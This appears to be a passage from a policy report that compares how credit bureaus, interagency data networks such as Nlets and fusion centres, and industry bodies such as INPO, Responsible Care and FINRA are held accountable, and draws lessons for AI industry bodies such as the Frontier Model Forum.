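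The improvement did not last everywhere. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) shows that Experian gave relief less often and that all three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer complaints in the most recent months. It also found nearly identical replies that a bureau had sent more than 1,000 times. According to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), the bureaus' software was rejecting batches of complaints that shared common phrases, which had become a problem as people began using ChatGPT to write them.

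Complaints have also become harder to interpret. The CFPB received 6.6 million in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and 88% were about credit or consumer reporting (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). In June 2026, the agency announced changes to its complaint portal and blamed credit-repair firms and social media influencers for abusing it (Berry, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026). Americans for Financial Reform, a consumer advocacy coalition, argued that people should be free to choose where to complain first. It added that companies had reported that more than two million people got relief through credit-reporting complaints in 2025.

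In August 2026 the CFPB went further and said it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints. *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly* (Jacobs, 2026) describes how, for more than a decade, people could opt in to having their accounts appear in a public database, which reporters and investigators used to find patterns. The CFPB called the accounts one-sided and unrepresentative. That is true of complaints in general, but the public had nowhere else to read how disputes went in consumers' own words. The agency could stop publishing them because doing so had always been its choice.

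### Medical debt, decided twice

On 18 March 2022 the three bureaus announced that they would drop many medical debts from credit reports. From July 2022 they would no longer list medical debts that people had paid off, and would wait a year instead of six months before listing an unpaid one. In the first half of 2023 they would also remove medical debts under $500. Equifax, Experian, and TransUnion (2022) estimated that these steps would remove nearly 70% of medical collection entries. The companies completed the changes in April 2023. In a joint statement, their chief executives said the changes followed months of industry research. Nobody outside the companies had a right to see that research or comment on a draft.

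The federal government took up the same subject two years later, when the CFPB proposed a rule in June 2024 to keep medical debt out of the reports lenders use. After notice and comment, it issued the final rule in January 2025. CDIA and a credit union group sued at once. The CFPB defended the rule at first, but in early February, under the new Trump administration, it agreed to a delay. Several non-profits and two consumers, including a Texas truck driver named David Deeds, then stepped in to defend the rule, according to NCLC's *Cornerstone Credit Union League et al. v. CFPB et al*.

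On 11 July 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the medical debt rule at the joint request of the CFPB and the companies that had sued it (CFPB, 2025). In *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), the court held that the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets bureaus report medical debts as long as the debts are coded to protect patients' privacy, so the agency could not ban that reporting.

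| | The bureaus' joint decision | The federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time from announcement or proposal to outcome | 13 months, to full effect | 13 months, to defeat in court |
| Debts it removed | Paid, under $500 or less than a year old | All medical debts, had it taken effect |
| Outsiders' say beforehand | No right to any | Anyone could comment |
| Reasons | A press release and a joint statement | A published explanation that answered comments |
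| Who could go to court | Mainly businesses with an antitrust claim | Anyone the rule harmed, with room for others to join |
| Lasting effect | Still in place in 2026 | None |

Judged only by results, the private route did better, because it removed entries for millions of people and the public procedure removed none. Consumer advocates had wanted a change for years and had little reason to object to how it came about.

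But the companies also decided who would be left out. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB's Medical Debt Credit Reporting Ban Faces Industry Suit* cites CFPB research that about 15 million people still had medical bills on their reports, with more than $49 billion in collection, or about $3,300 each on average. Wu (2026), in *The Latest on Keeping Medical Debt Out of Credit Reports*, says study after study has found that medical debt is a poor guide to whether someone will repay a loan. If so, it is hard to see why a $400 bill should disappear and a $600 one should stay. The industry disputes that research and argued that the CFPB had relied on an outdated 2014 report. In a rule-making, the agency would have had to explain the $500 threshold. The bureaus did not have to, and they could move it again. The threshold also does not help the couple with the $220 bill, which would have been removed from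 their file if it had come from a hospital.

The bureaus' decision wasn't wholly private either, since they acted ahead of a federal review of the subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *Experian, Equifax, TransUnion to Cut Most Medical Debt Reports* (2022). This gives some support to Mueller and Yoo's claim that the threat of regulation keeps private rules strict. The court's ruling has since removed much of that threat at the federal level, because only Congress can now clearly change the rule. Several states have banned or restricted medical debt on credit reports, but CDIA's *Federal Court Finds That FCRA Expressly Permits Credit Reports to Include Medical* (2025) argues that federal law overrides such bans, which is still disputed.

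The only lawsuit over how the bureaus reached their decision came from people who wanted the debts back on the reports. A doctor and a medical practice claimed that the three companies had illegally agreed not to compete on what they reported. A federal court in California first dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked the kind of injury that antitrust law requires. In December 2025 the judge let a collection agency's claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Agencies Get Mixed Ruling in Medical Debt Antitrust Case* (2025), and the bureaus have since tried to appeal. Patients with debts above the cutoff have no comparable claim. If the agency wins, the bureaus will be liable under antitrust law for a joint decision that helped millions of consumers.

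### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act supplies

The Act gives individuals four things that no law gives to people affected by the Frontier Model Forum or SAFA.

A company that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them so, and they can then get a free copy from the bureau that supplied it, as the FTC explained in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. Without that notice, most people would never learn that a shared record had affected them.

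Credit bureaus must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", and both the bureau and the furnisher must investigate a dispute by a deadline. The complaint figures show that they can do this badly, but a regulator or court can measure their conduct against the duty and the deadline.

Credit bureaus have a regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which can examine the larger bureaus from the inside and has ordered them to stop relying on furnishers whose data proved unreliable. How much it uses that power depends on who runs it. In August 2025 it proposed raising the threshold for supervising a reporting company above $7 million in annual receipts, which would mainly free smaller bureaus from examination.

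A consumer can sue for losses caused by carelessness, and can get between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving a loss. A company that loses also pays the consumer's legal fees, so a lawyer can afford to take a small case. The Supreme Court narrowed this right in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, often because of a similar name. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a third party could seek damages. In the Court's view, the false marks in the other people's files had not yet harmed them.

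These rights have given the public a good deal of information it could not have gotten through records requests to the bureaus. The FTC's accuracy study was possible because every participant could order their own files and dispute them. The complaint figures exist because a statute required the companies to report and an agency to publish.

These rights cover only the individual file, however. A consumer can dispute a balance but not the code that records it, the matching software or the $500 threshold. Disputing also takes time and persistence, and the burden is uneven. The CFPB's 2022 report cites research showing that people with disputes on their credit records were more likely to live in mostly Black or mostly Hispanic neighbourhoods.

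### Where AI bodies differ

The main things AI companies share through the Forum are not about people. An entry on a jailbreak, for example, is not about anyone who could ask to see it and correct it. If the companies set a threshold for biological risk too high, everyone who might be exposed is in danger, but none of them has a file, receives a notice or has a personal reason to check.

The facts behind an AI body's decisions are also harder to check. The couple knew whether they had paid their old provider, but no member of the public knows how much help a model would give someone trying to grow a virus, and even specialists may disagree about it. A credit bureau makes millions of small decisions, so researchers can sample them and work out an error rate. An AI body might make a dozen important decisions a year, which is too few to learn much from averages, so the reasons for each decision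 matter more.

The comparison with credit bureaus is closest when AI companies share warnings about customers, as they do with accounts they suspect of copying models. Like a bad credit entry, a warning can follow a customer from one company to the next. As with the Argentine banks, a company might close an account it thinks is probably harmless if it expects its rivals to do so. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects only individuals, so it would not help a university laboratory or a startup that a developer flagged by mistake.

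Copying the Act for those warnings would let an operator running thousands of false accounts learn which ones the companies had spotted and how. Credit files mostly avoid this problem because a borrower can do little harm by learning what lenders know. American banking law already treats suspicion differently from credit history for this reason. A bank that reports a customer to the Treasury for suspected money laundering must not tell the customer, who has no right to see or dispute the report.

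## What do interagency data networks show about decisions made between governments?

Government agencies also pool records. In the United States, networks made up entirely of public agencies have often been hard to see into, because each agency answers for its own part while agencies negotiate the shared rules with each other. This happens even though the law requires more of public agencies than of a credit bureau. Anyone can request an agency's documents, and voters can replace the officials in charge of it.

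### Rules made by agreement

Fahey (2022), in *Data Federalism*, traces the problem to the nature of data. Unlike money, a database can be shared with another government without the state losing it. Records also become more useful when combined, so governments have good reason to pool their data and little reason to guard it. Fahey points out that American federalism is supposed to divide power between governments, but pooling data duplicates that power, so even the smallest police department can search the records of all the others.

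Congress usually sets the terms when the federal government and the states work together, as it did for public health insurance, but it has mostly not done so for data sharing. The largest pool of shared data is probably the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a set of linked FBI databases that handles about 12 million transactions a day. The FBI's usual legal authority for it is a 1924 spending law, passed before computer networks existed, that let the attorney general collect crime records and exchange them with other officials.

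Privacy law leaves a similar gap. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally requires a federal agency to get a person's consent before sharing their record, but this rule doesn't apply when the federal government receives data from a state. It also has exceptions for law enforcement and for "routine uses" that an agency announces in advance, and agencies tend to describe those uses very broadly.

Governments rely on written agreements with one another instead of statutes. Fahey compares these agreements to treaties because they bind the governments that sign them and also determine what happens to those governments' residents. Twenty-one such agreements with state agencies let the FBI run face searches on driving-licence photographs. Members of Congress from both parties were alarmed when the programme became widely known in 2019, and few seemed to think they had authorised it. The agreements follow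 no standard procedure, the signatories seldom publish them, and the officials who negotiate them are often the ones who want the data.

A permanent data pool also needs managers, and Fahey calls the resulting bodies "cross-governmental bureaucracies". A board of 35 people, drawn from state, local and federal agencies and from criminal justice associations, helps run the NCIC. Formally it only advises the FBI's director, but every agency that uses the NCIC signs an agreement that incorporates the board's minutes and the standards it recommends, so the advice binds them by contract. A separate council governs access for purposes outside criminal justice, such as background checks on job applicants. It can make binding rules, and it hears disputes about them first. Fahey knows of no attempt to have a court review those rules, and is unsure what law a court would apply.

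Neither body is wholly federal or wholly state. A person who wanted to know how the government looks after her records would face what Fahey calls an "almost insurmountable task". She would have to work out which body made the decision, find an agreement that may never have become public, and then determine whose law covers it. Records requests are of limited help. When Fahey used them in her own research, officials often could not find the documents at the first attempt. Constitutional law doesn't fill the gap either, because courts mainly ask whether a state joined a programme freely and have little to say about one that both governments wanted.

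Fahey describes how these bodies work but expressly leaves open whether any of them works well. She sees advantages in them because officials can adapt an agreement to new technology faster than a legislature can amend a statute, and because states have more bargaining power than in programmes that Congress designs. The lack of legislation is also a choice, since Congress can write detailed rules, as it did in 1994 for sharing DNA profiles, with criminal penalties for mishandling them.

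### Why the controls on public money do not reach data

Fahey later took up the subject with Castro Fernandez, a computer scientist. Their paper, *The Structural Law of Data* (2026), compares the federal government's handling of data with its handling of money, which the Constitution controls tightly.

| | Public money | Government data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No agency may spend until Congress passes a law that says so | Agencies may generally collect and use data unless a law stops them |
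| Who decides | Congress and the President, who weigh every use against the others | Specialists in the agencies that want the data, often in IT or purchasing |
| Who looks after it | Mainly the Treasury | Each agency, in its own systems |
| How it moves | Only as Congress allows | By a deal between the two agencies |
| What the public can check | Regular national accounts | Broad notices and partial inventories |

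Controlling an agency's budget doesn't control its data, because the government collects most of its data from the public at little cost and can put it to new uses for free. Federal auditors counted about 1,200 AI projects, planned or running, at 20 agencies. An agency must publish a notice when it creates or changes a database of records about individuals, but Fahey and Castro Fernandez found only four notices since 2000 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Some of the projects may use no personal records, but that is unlikely to be true of nearly all of them.

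The same arrangement can also produce too little sharing, since an agency can withhold data that would embarrass it. The comparison with money is weak in one respect, because keeping public money in one treasury makes it safer, while giving one office access to all personal records creates a new danger. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give designated officials access to all unclassified records in order to find waste and fraud. This centralised access without adding the public accounts and yearly votes that make central control of money tolerable. Fahey and Castro Fernandez want Congress to authorise databases specifically and to make more use of laws that expire unless renewed.

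### How a police query reaches a driver's record

Nlets, a network that carries messages between police forces, shows how these arrangements affect individual drivers. Nlets says it is a non-profit founded in 1967 and owned by the states. Its federal members include Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It compares itself to a highway and stresses that it owns none of the data it carries. Officials in several states have said it handles almost 1.5 billion transactions a year, but Fahey found that it publishes little about its funding or policies.

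An Arizona trooper who stops a speeding Californian uses Nlets to check the driver's licence. Immigration agents can use the same route, which UW Center for Human Rights' *Roadside Assist* (2026), from the University of Washington, describes for Washington State:

1. An agent enters a car's number plate, along with a code for the kind of search. The query carries a nine-character identifier, issued by the FBI, that shows which agency is asking.
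2. Nlets checks the identifier and forwards the query to the state that holds the record.
3. The Washington State Patrol's system, called ACCESS, receives it and queries the state's Department of Licensing.
4. The department's computer sends back the registered owner's details automatically.
5. The agent checks the owner's name against federal immigration databases.

Nlets says the exchange between agencies takes about 1.5 seconds on average. Agents have testified that they go to places they consider "target rich" and run the plates of the cars they see there. Marcos (2026) explains in *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline*, a later report from the same university centre, that an arrest can follow within minutes.

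### What the governors had not been told

In November 2025, 40 Democratic members of Congress warned 19 governors that their states might be "inadvertently sharing drivers' data with federal immigration authorities", according to The National Law Review's *Lawmakers Warn Governors About Sharing Drivers’ Data with Federal Government* (2025). Figures in the letter, which Nlets gave Congress, show that the network carried more than 290 million queries for driver data in the year to October 2025 (Senator Wyden's office, 2025). ICE made 292,114 of them and its investigative branch, Homeland Security Investigations, made 605,116, together about 0.3% of the total.

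The states had the power to refuse. Each one chooses what data to offer through Nlets, which searches to allow and which agencies to answer. Yet Nlets knew of only four states that had blocked ICE, and Washington had just become the fifth. Several others had laws or policies meant to keep drivers' data from immigration authorities, and the lawmakers gave three reasons why these often failed:

- They bound the motor vehicle department, while the state police ran the connection to Nlets.
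- They told state employees what not to do, while a computer answered the queries.
- They banned sharing for immigration enforcement, while federal queries did not give a purpose.

The lawmakers concluded that governors, attorneys general and legislators had never received a full briefing on the scale of the sharing or on the controls available to them. Events in Washington state give this some support. The governor's office there blocked one branch of ICE soon after members of Congress contacted it, although the prospect of bad publicity may have mattered as much as the new information.

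### Washington closes one route at a time

Washington State had tried to solve this problem before. In 2018 the *Seattle Times* revealed that staff at the state's licensing department were emailing drivers' records to immigration agents. The governor apologised, the department stopped the emails and cancelled several federal accounts on its search database, and in 2019 the legislature banned the use of state resources for this kind of enforcement. In July 2025 a television station showed that ICE was searching the database again. The department denied it, admitted it the next day, and closed ICE's remaining accounts in August, but agents could still get the same records through Nlets.

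The November block on Nlets was also partial. It covered ICE's deportation branch but not CBP, which had made the query in eight of the nine arrests the university centre had confirmed by then. The state added Homeland Security Investigations to the block in January 2026 but left CBP's access open. When the State Patrol's system refuses a query, agents often resend it under another agency's identifier, according to Through the Static's *UWCHR examines DMV-to-DHS pipeline in four states and highlights four loopholes* (2026), an activist news site's account of the centre's October report. By then the centre had linked 356 arrests to Nlets. It had also found that Maryland and Washington had broken their own laws in how they shared data, and apparently no one was sanctioned.

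The centre campaigns against this sharing, and its confirmed cases are a tiny fraction of the 2.7 million federal queries for Washington's records in the first eleven months of 2025. Many of those queries were lawful, such as document checks at the Canadian border. But Maryland had a similar experience. *Maryland blocked sharing driver data sharing with ICE* (Zawodny, 2026) reports that agents kept using the state's driver records for traffic stops and arrests after it passed a law limiting ICE's access to them.

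Washington's officials could correct the mistakes they controlled, but several bodies controlled the system between them:

| Body | What it controls | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Licensing | The driver records | The governor and the state's voters |
| Washington State Patrol | Which agencies get an answer | The governor and the state's voters |
| Nlets | The format, checking and routing of queries | The agencies that belong to it |
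| FBI | The identifiers that agencies use | The President and Congress |
| ICE and CBP | Whom agents look up and arrest | The President and Congress |

Each of these bodies could plausibly claim to have done its job. The licensing department had closed the accounts it managed, the State Patrol had blocked the identifiers it was told to block, and Nlets had delivered valid queries. The arrests depended on how these separate actions combined. Washington's voters can press their governor to block CBP too, but no single state's voters can make the whole network require a reason with every query or stop federal agents from borrowing each other's identifiers.

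### Fusion centres

Responsibility can be just as hard to assign when officials share an office. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal, state and local agencies set up "fusion centres", where police officers, FBI agents and others work together and search one another's records. Fahey counts 79 of them. They soon took on other work. In a 2018 Department of Homeland Security survey of 78 centres, only one dealt exclusively with terrorism. In an earlier count, 67 of 78 worked on gangs and 51 on healthcare or public health.

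Scholars often call the centres state agencies, but Fahey finds little legal basis for the label. Most states have no law that specifically creates the centres. Federal, state and local governments all supply staff and money, and more than 40% of the centres share premises with an FBI field office. The founding agreements are often secret. The Las Vegas centre's agreement, which became public, sets up a board of governors from the participating agencies and gives them voting rights.

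In 2012, a Senate subcommittee concluded that the centres had produced little useful intelligence about terrorism and that the Department of Homeland Security could not reliably say how much it had spent on them. The department called the findings outdated and misleading. Federal grants had given the senators a reason to investigate, which fits Fahey and Castro Fernandez's point that the government watches money more closely than data. A state legislature could ask similar questions about its own officers, but it would have no authority over the federal staff working alongside them.

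### When a member wants to leave

The main protection these agreements offer a dissatisfied state is the right to withdraw. One such agreement covered Crosscheck, an exchange run by Kansas through which states compared their voter rolls to find people registered in more than one place. The files included Social Security numbers, but the agreement did not prohibit sending them insecurely. A lawsuit halted the programme in 2019.

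The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit run by its member states, does similar work with more safeguards. It compares voter rolls with driving-licence and other records to find people who have moved, died or registered twice, and has members write to eligible residents who have not registered. Several Republican-led states have left since 2022, with officials objecting to these letters and to how ERIC was governed. Campaign groups have sought the lists that ERIC sends to its members, and some states have resisted, partly because they agreed to confidentiality terms when they joined.

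These departures show that elected officials can hold a network to account. But when a state leaves, it and the remaining members stop sharing records, so everyone's lists become less accurate. The state also loses its say in what the remaining members decide.

Sometimes a government can't really leave a data-sharing network. Under Secure Communities, a federal programme that began in 2008, states sent arrested people's fingerprints to immigration authorities under agreements that either side could end. When several states tried to end theirs, the federal government announced that the programme had never been voluntary, cancelled all the agreements and kept taking the data.

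In 2026, the Trump administration sought personal details, including Social Security numbers, of 17 million commercial drivers from a national database. It threatened to end federal funding for the database unless it had the records by 17 August. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the real purpose was immigration enforcement (Pinder, 2026, *A tussle over driver's license data that could affect NY, NJ commutes*). New York alone consults the database about 30,000 times a day, so it could hardly manage without it. In September, *As California debated sharing data on drivers* (Fry and Johnson, 2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had subpoenaed the records from the non-profit that runs the database. Because the states' records were in one place, a federal agency could demand them all from the operator instead of asking each state.

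### Operational need, audits and public members

Defenders of these networks can point out that a trooper beside a motorway needs an answer in seconds, and that the 0.3% figure suggests most Nlets queries have nothing to do with ICE. In a joint statement with the State Patrol and the licensing department, Washington's governor promised to protect drivers' data "without compromising legitimate law enforcement investigations", according to The Spokesman-Review. The lawmakers responded that blocked agencies could still ask for records, and that a state employee would review each request first. That would suit an investigation that lasts weeks better than a roadside check, and it would be slow if every state had to review hundreds of thousands of requests. The need for speed therefore justifies some automatic access, but it doesn't settle who should have it.

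The FBI already audits agencies that use the NCIC, and Washington State's own logs showed that ICE's deportation branch had searched the state's licensing database more than 100,000 times between 2016 and 2018. Without such records, the university centre could hardly have connected arrests to searches. But an audit can check only what the system records. It can show whether an agency was entitled to search, but it can't easily show why an agent searched if nobody had to give a reason. Even the totals can be uncertain, since the State Patrol and the licensing department gave the centre very different figures.

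Public members on the governing boards would also help with the public's lack of influence. The NCIC's advisory board mainly represents the agencies that supply and use the records, and Fahey is struck by how little say the public has in it. A public member could ask why queries include no stated purpose, or insist on minutes that an outsider can understand. One or two public members would still be outvoted, and they would depend on the police for technical explanations. They might do the most good by telling elected officials what the system allows, since the governors apparently did not know.

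### How far this applies to AI bodies

The Frontier Model Forum's members also share rules that no single member answers for. If a developer leaves a jailbreak unfixed because the Forum's rating scale puts it at a low level, and a criminal then uses it, the developer can reply that it followed the industry's scale, and the Forum can reply that each company decides what to fix. Both replies could be true. An injured person could still sue the developer but could not make the Forum revise the scale.

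AI bodies can also drift from their original purpose, as the fusion centres did. The Forum's members later also used its channel for safety warnings to share evidence that rivals were copying their models. The Forum's agreement does limit what recipients may do with the material, while ICE gives no purpose when it queries Nlets. But only the members can tell whether recipients follow those limits.

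The comparison is weaker on what the public loses. Joining a network can reduce voters' control over a state police force, but a company has no electorate to lose control when it joins a consortium. Cooperation may even make companies easier to criticise, because one published framework replaces several private ones. The Forum also has only six members, compared with about 18,000 agencies that can reach state driver records, so each member can probably find out how the shared system works. Finding out will be harder if the Forum extends the agreement to other developers, as it plans to.

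Finding out what went wrong would be much harder with an AI body. The university centre got its query counts from two state agencies, but no law would make the Forum or its members give a researcher an equivalent log. The commercial drivers' case also suggests a risk to the companies. If an AI body kept copies of what its members shared, including the details of suspicious customers, a government agency could try to obtain all of it for a purpose the members never intended.

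Adding government representatives to a body such as SAFA would not by itself make it answerable to the public. Every principal member of Nlets is a state or territory, or part of its government, yet governors had to learn from members of Congress what their own states were sharing.

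## When have closed industry bodies made an industry safer?

The best example of a closed industry body that probably made its industry safer is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it after the Three Mile Island accident, and it inspects their plants and keeps its ratings secret. The chemical industry set up its own programme, Responsible Care, after the deadlier Bhopal disaster, with much weaker results on pollution. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that SAFA's founders used as their model, has a mixed record.

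### Why a safety body might need privacy

An engineer who reports her own mistake risks her job, and her employer risks a lawsuit or a fine. She has less to lose if only people who can learn from the mistake will read about it. INPO officials made a similar argument to Congress's auditors, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They said utilities would be less open with evaluators if the public could read the results, and would turn defensive to protect their finances and reputations. They also pointed out that INPO judged plants against standards higher than the law required, so a plant could do badly without breaking any rule. If the public saw those results, a company might aim only for the legal minimum.

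Some findings are dangerous to publish. A prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a virus helps the engineers who have to block it, but also anyone who wants the virus. Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the company privately and publish it after a set time, often 90 days. That works for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, where a fix reaches every user at once. It works badly once a developer has released a model's files, because nobody can recall the copies and the finding may stay dangerous for years.

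Companies also know things that regulators don't. Nguyen and colleagues note that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector. In the early 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sent small teams of experienced inspectors to assess how plants were managed. Staff responsible for those inspections acknowledged to GAO that INPO's evaluations were similar but more comprehensive.

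The need for expertise justifies giving companies a role, but not hiding what they decide. The danger of publication justifies withholding the details of a flaw, but seldom its existence. Only the argument about candour supports keeping whole reports private, and it holds only if people would stay quiet when they expected their reports to be published. The history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly tests this, because the nuclear industry had public and private reporting at the same time.

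### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

In 1991 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was evaluating each plant about every 17 months. It rates plants from 1, the best, to 5. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the industry's chief executives learn the ratings at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to sit among people whose businesses he has put at risk.

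American reactor owners have good reason to care about safety at one another's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which covers damage from nuclear accidents, they all have to contribute if an accident at any American plant costs more than that plant's own insurance will pay. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes the utilities' support for INPO, the industry's safety body, to their recognition that one company's actions affect all of them.

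A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. INPO gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities sponsor, which considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. But the mutual insurer covers the utilities' own property and the cost of replacing lost electricity. GAO found that in 1991 the insurers that covered harm to the public did not receive the evaluations.

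INPO has no legal power over utilities, but the NRC can close a plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, one of the cases Rees describes, peer pressure moved the company only after the NRC had used that power. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives left early the next year.

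The NRC also had access to INPO's evaluations. From August 1990, NRC inspectors had to read every one and check that the utility had reported any serious safety problem to the agency. They could not take the documents away, copy them for colleagues or base regulatory action on them. This gave the government the information without creating a record that the public could request. INPO's separate reports on events at plants did reach the NRC's files, but an appeals court later allowed the agency to withhold them.

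Only part of the US nuclear industry's safety system was secret. Utilities had to report significant events, such as reactor shutdowns, directly to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and anyone could read those reports. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, kept private its analysis of the events and its view of which plants were weakest. Utilities kept cooperating with INPO even though the public could learn the basic facts of what had gone wrong. The record supports keeping some frank criticism private, but it does not show a general need to hide accidents.

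### What the public lost

The NRC also sends warnings to plants and publishes them. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, NRC staff decided not to issue a warning because INPO had already told the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year, so it skipped roughly one for every 15 it published. One of the unissued notices concerned relief valves whose wrong settings could have disabled a safety system. The plants knew about the problem, but people living near them received no such warning. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry about the same problem.

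INPO's work also displaced some public inspection. The NRC sent its management-assessment teams to ten plants in 1981, but in 1982 it cut the programme to between three and six plants a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations. The effect was limited, since the NRC's main inspection programme continued, and GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the agency was relying on INPO in place of its own inspections. SAFA could similarly draw work away from CAISI.

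### Whether INPO made plants safer

American reactors have become much more reliable. In 1980 the average reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times a year, and by the early 1990s it did so less than twice a year. These emergency shutdowns are a safety feature, but frequent ones are a sign that equipment or operators are failing.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every American utility with a reactor joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. NEI, the industry's trade association, claims steady improvement over the previous 20 years in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), and credits the NRC, INPO and the utilities' own culture. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found another cause in 2012. Reactors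 produced about 10% more after states deregulated electricity and a few large companies bought up plants, mainly because the reactors spent less time out of service.

Because the ratings are secret, outsiders also cannot easily check whether plants that INPO rated badly went on to have more trouble, or whether they improved after a poor rating. Such a study would be the best evidence of whether INPO works.

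INPO has had failures too. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, down to a thin inner lining. The corrosion had been going on for years, and both INPO, a private body, and the NRC, a public one, had examined the plant during that time and missed it. A second evaluator helps less if it looks at the same things as the first.

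INPO's record is still the best support for closed cooperation. Rees describes how the mechanism worked, and the improvement was large and began soon after INPO was founded. The evidence supports INPO and the NRC working together, but we can infer little from it about how INPO would have done alone.

### Responsible Care and the pollution data

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours, and required its members to adopt them. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

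Bhopal also led Congress to pass a law in 1986 that made factories report the toxic chemicals they released each year. The government publishes each factory's reports in the Toxics Release Inventory. Outsiders could use this data to test the industry programme that the disaster had also prompted.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tracked about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release. They scored each plant by the gap between that estimate and the releases it reported. This allows a fair comparison between large and small plants, and measures a paint factory against other paint factories.

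Dirtier firms, which had the most to improve, were more likely to join Responsible Care. But King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They argue that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because the association had no real way to punish it.

In two later studies, both published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. One found that membership raised toxic air emissions by about 16%, but the other found that it cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by about 69%.

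The programme may have worked where it served its members' interests. An explosion can kill a company's workers and stop its production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If this explanation is right, AI companies are likely to cooperate well against dangers that also hurt them, such as stolen models or embarrassing jailbreaks, and to do less about harm that falls mainly on others. An industry body could then gain a general reputation for safety by protecting its members, even if it did little to protect anyone else.

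The association later required outside auditors to certify its members. The programme King and Lenox studied still relied on trust, so it was closer to today's Frontier Model Forum than to today's Responsible Care.

### FINRA's powers and its openness

Congress gave brokers' self-regulation a legal basis in 1938, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. Unlike INPO, FINRA can punish its members directly by fining them, barring individuals and expelling firms. It levied $65.4 million in fines in 2024, according to Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), a law firm that opposes FINRA's in-house hearings. The courts are now considering how far FINRA can go in barring individuals or expelling firms before the SEC has reviewed the case.

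The SEC reviews some of FINRA's proposed rules more closely than others. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists ten notices from 15 October to 23 November 2026. Six were for rules that took effect as soon as FINRA filed them, which the law allows for some kinds of rule, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. Two announced the SEC's approval of a rule, one opened proceedings on whether to approve a rule about arbitration, and one invited comments on FINRA's board. The SEC can therefore often object to a rule only after it has taken effect. Its reviews of other rules can be slow and thorough. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026) shows that FINRA filed a rule on brokers' outside activities in January 2026 and that the SEC was still deciding whether to approve it in May.

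FOIA does not apply to FINRA, and critics with very different interests complain that it is hard to hold to account. Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued in 2014 that FINRA is not truly accountable to the public, the industry or the government. In 2010 FINRA's members voted by 67% for proposals that included more disclosure, but the vote did not bind the board, which had opposed them, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra proxy proposals may never see the light of day* (2010). PIABA (2026), an association of investors' lawyers, objects that FINRA restricted who can serve as an arbitrator without meaningful notice or comment. Arbitrators now need a four-year degree and some professional experience, which PIABA says makes them more like the firms than the customers. Even a self-regulator under federal supervision can make a consequential change outside the formal procedure.

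FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records in a free database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used it to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of these found another in the industry within a year. FINRA's punishments evidently left many repeat offenders in place. Researchers could find this out only because FINRA publishes records of individual brokers, whereas INPO keeps its plant ratings secret.

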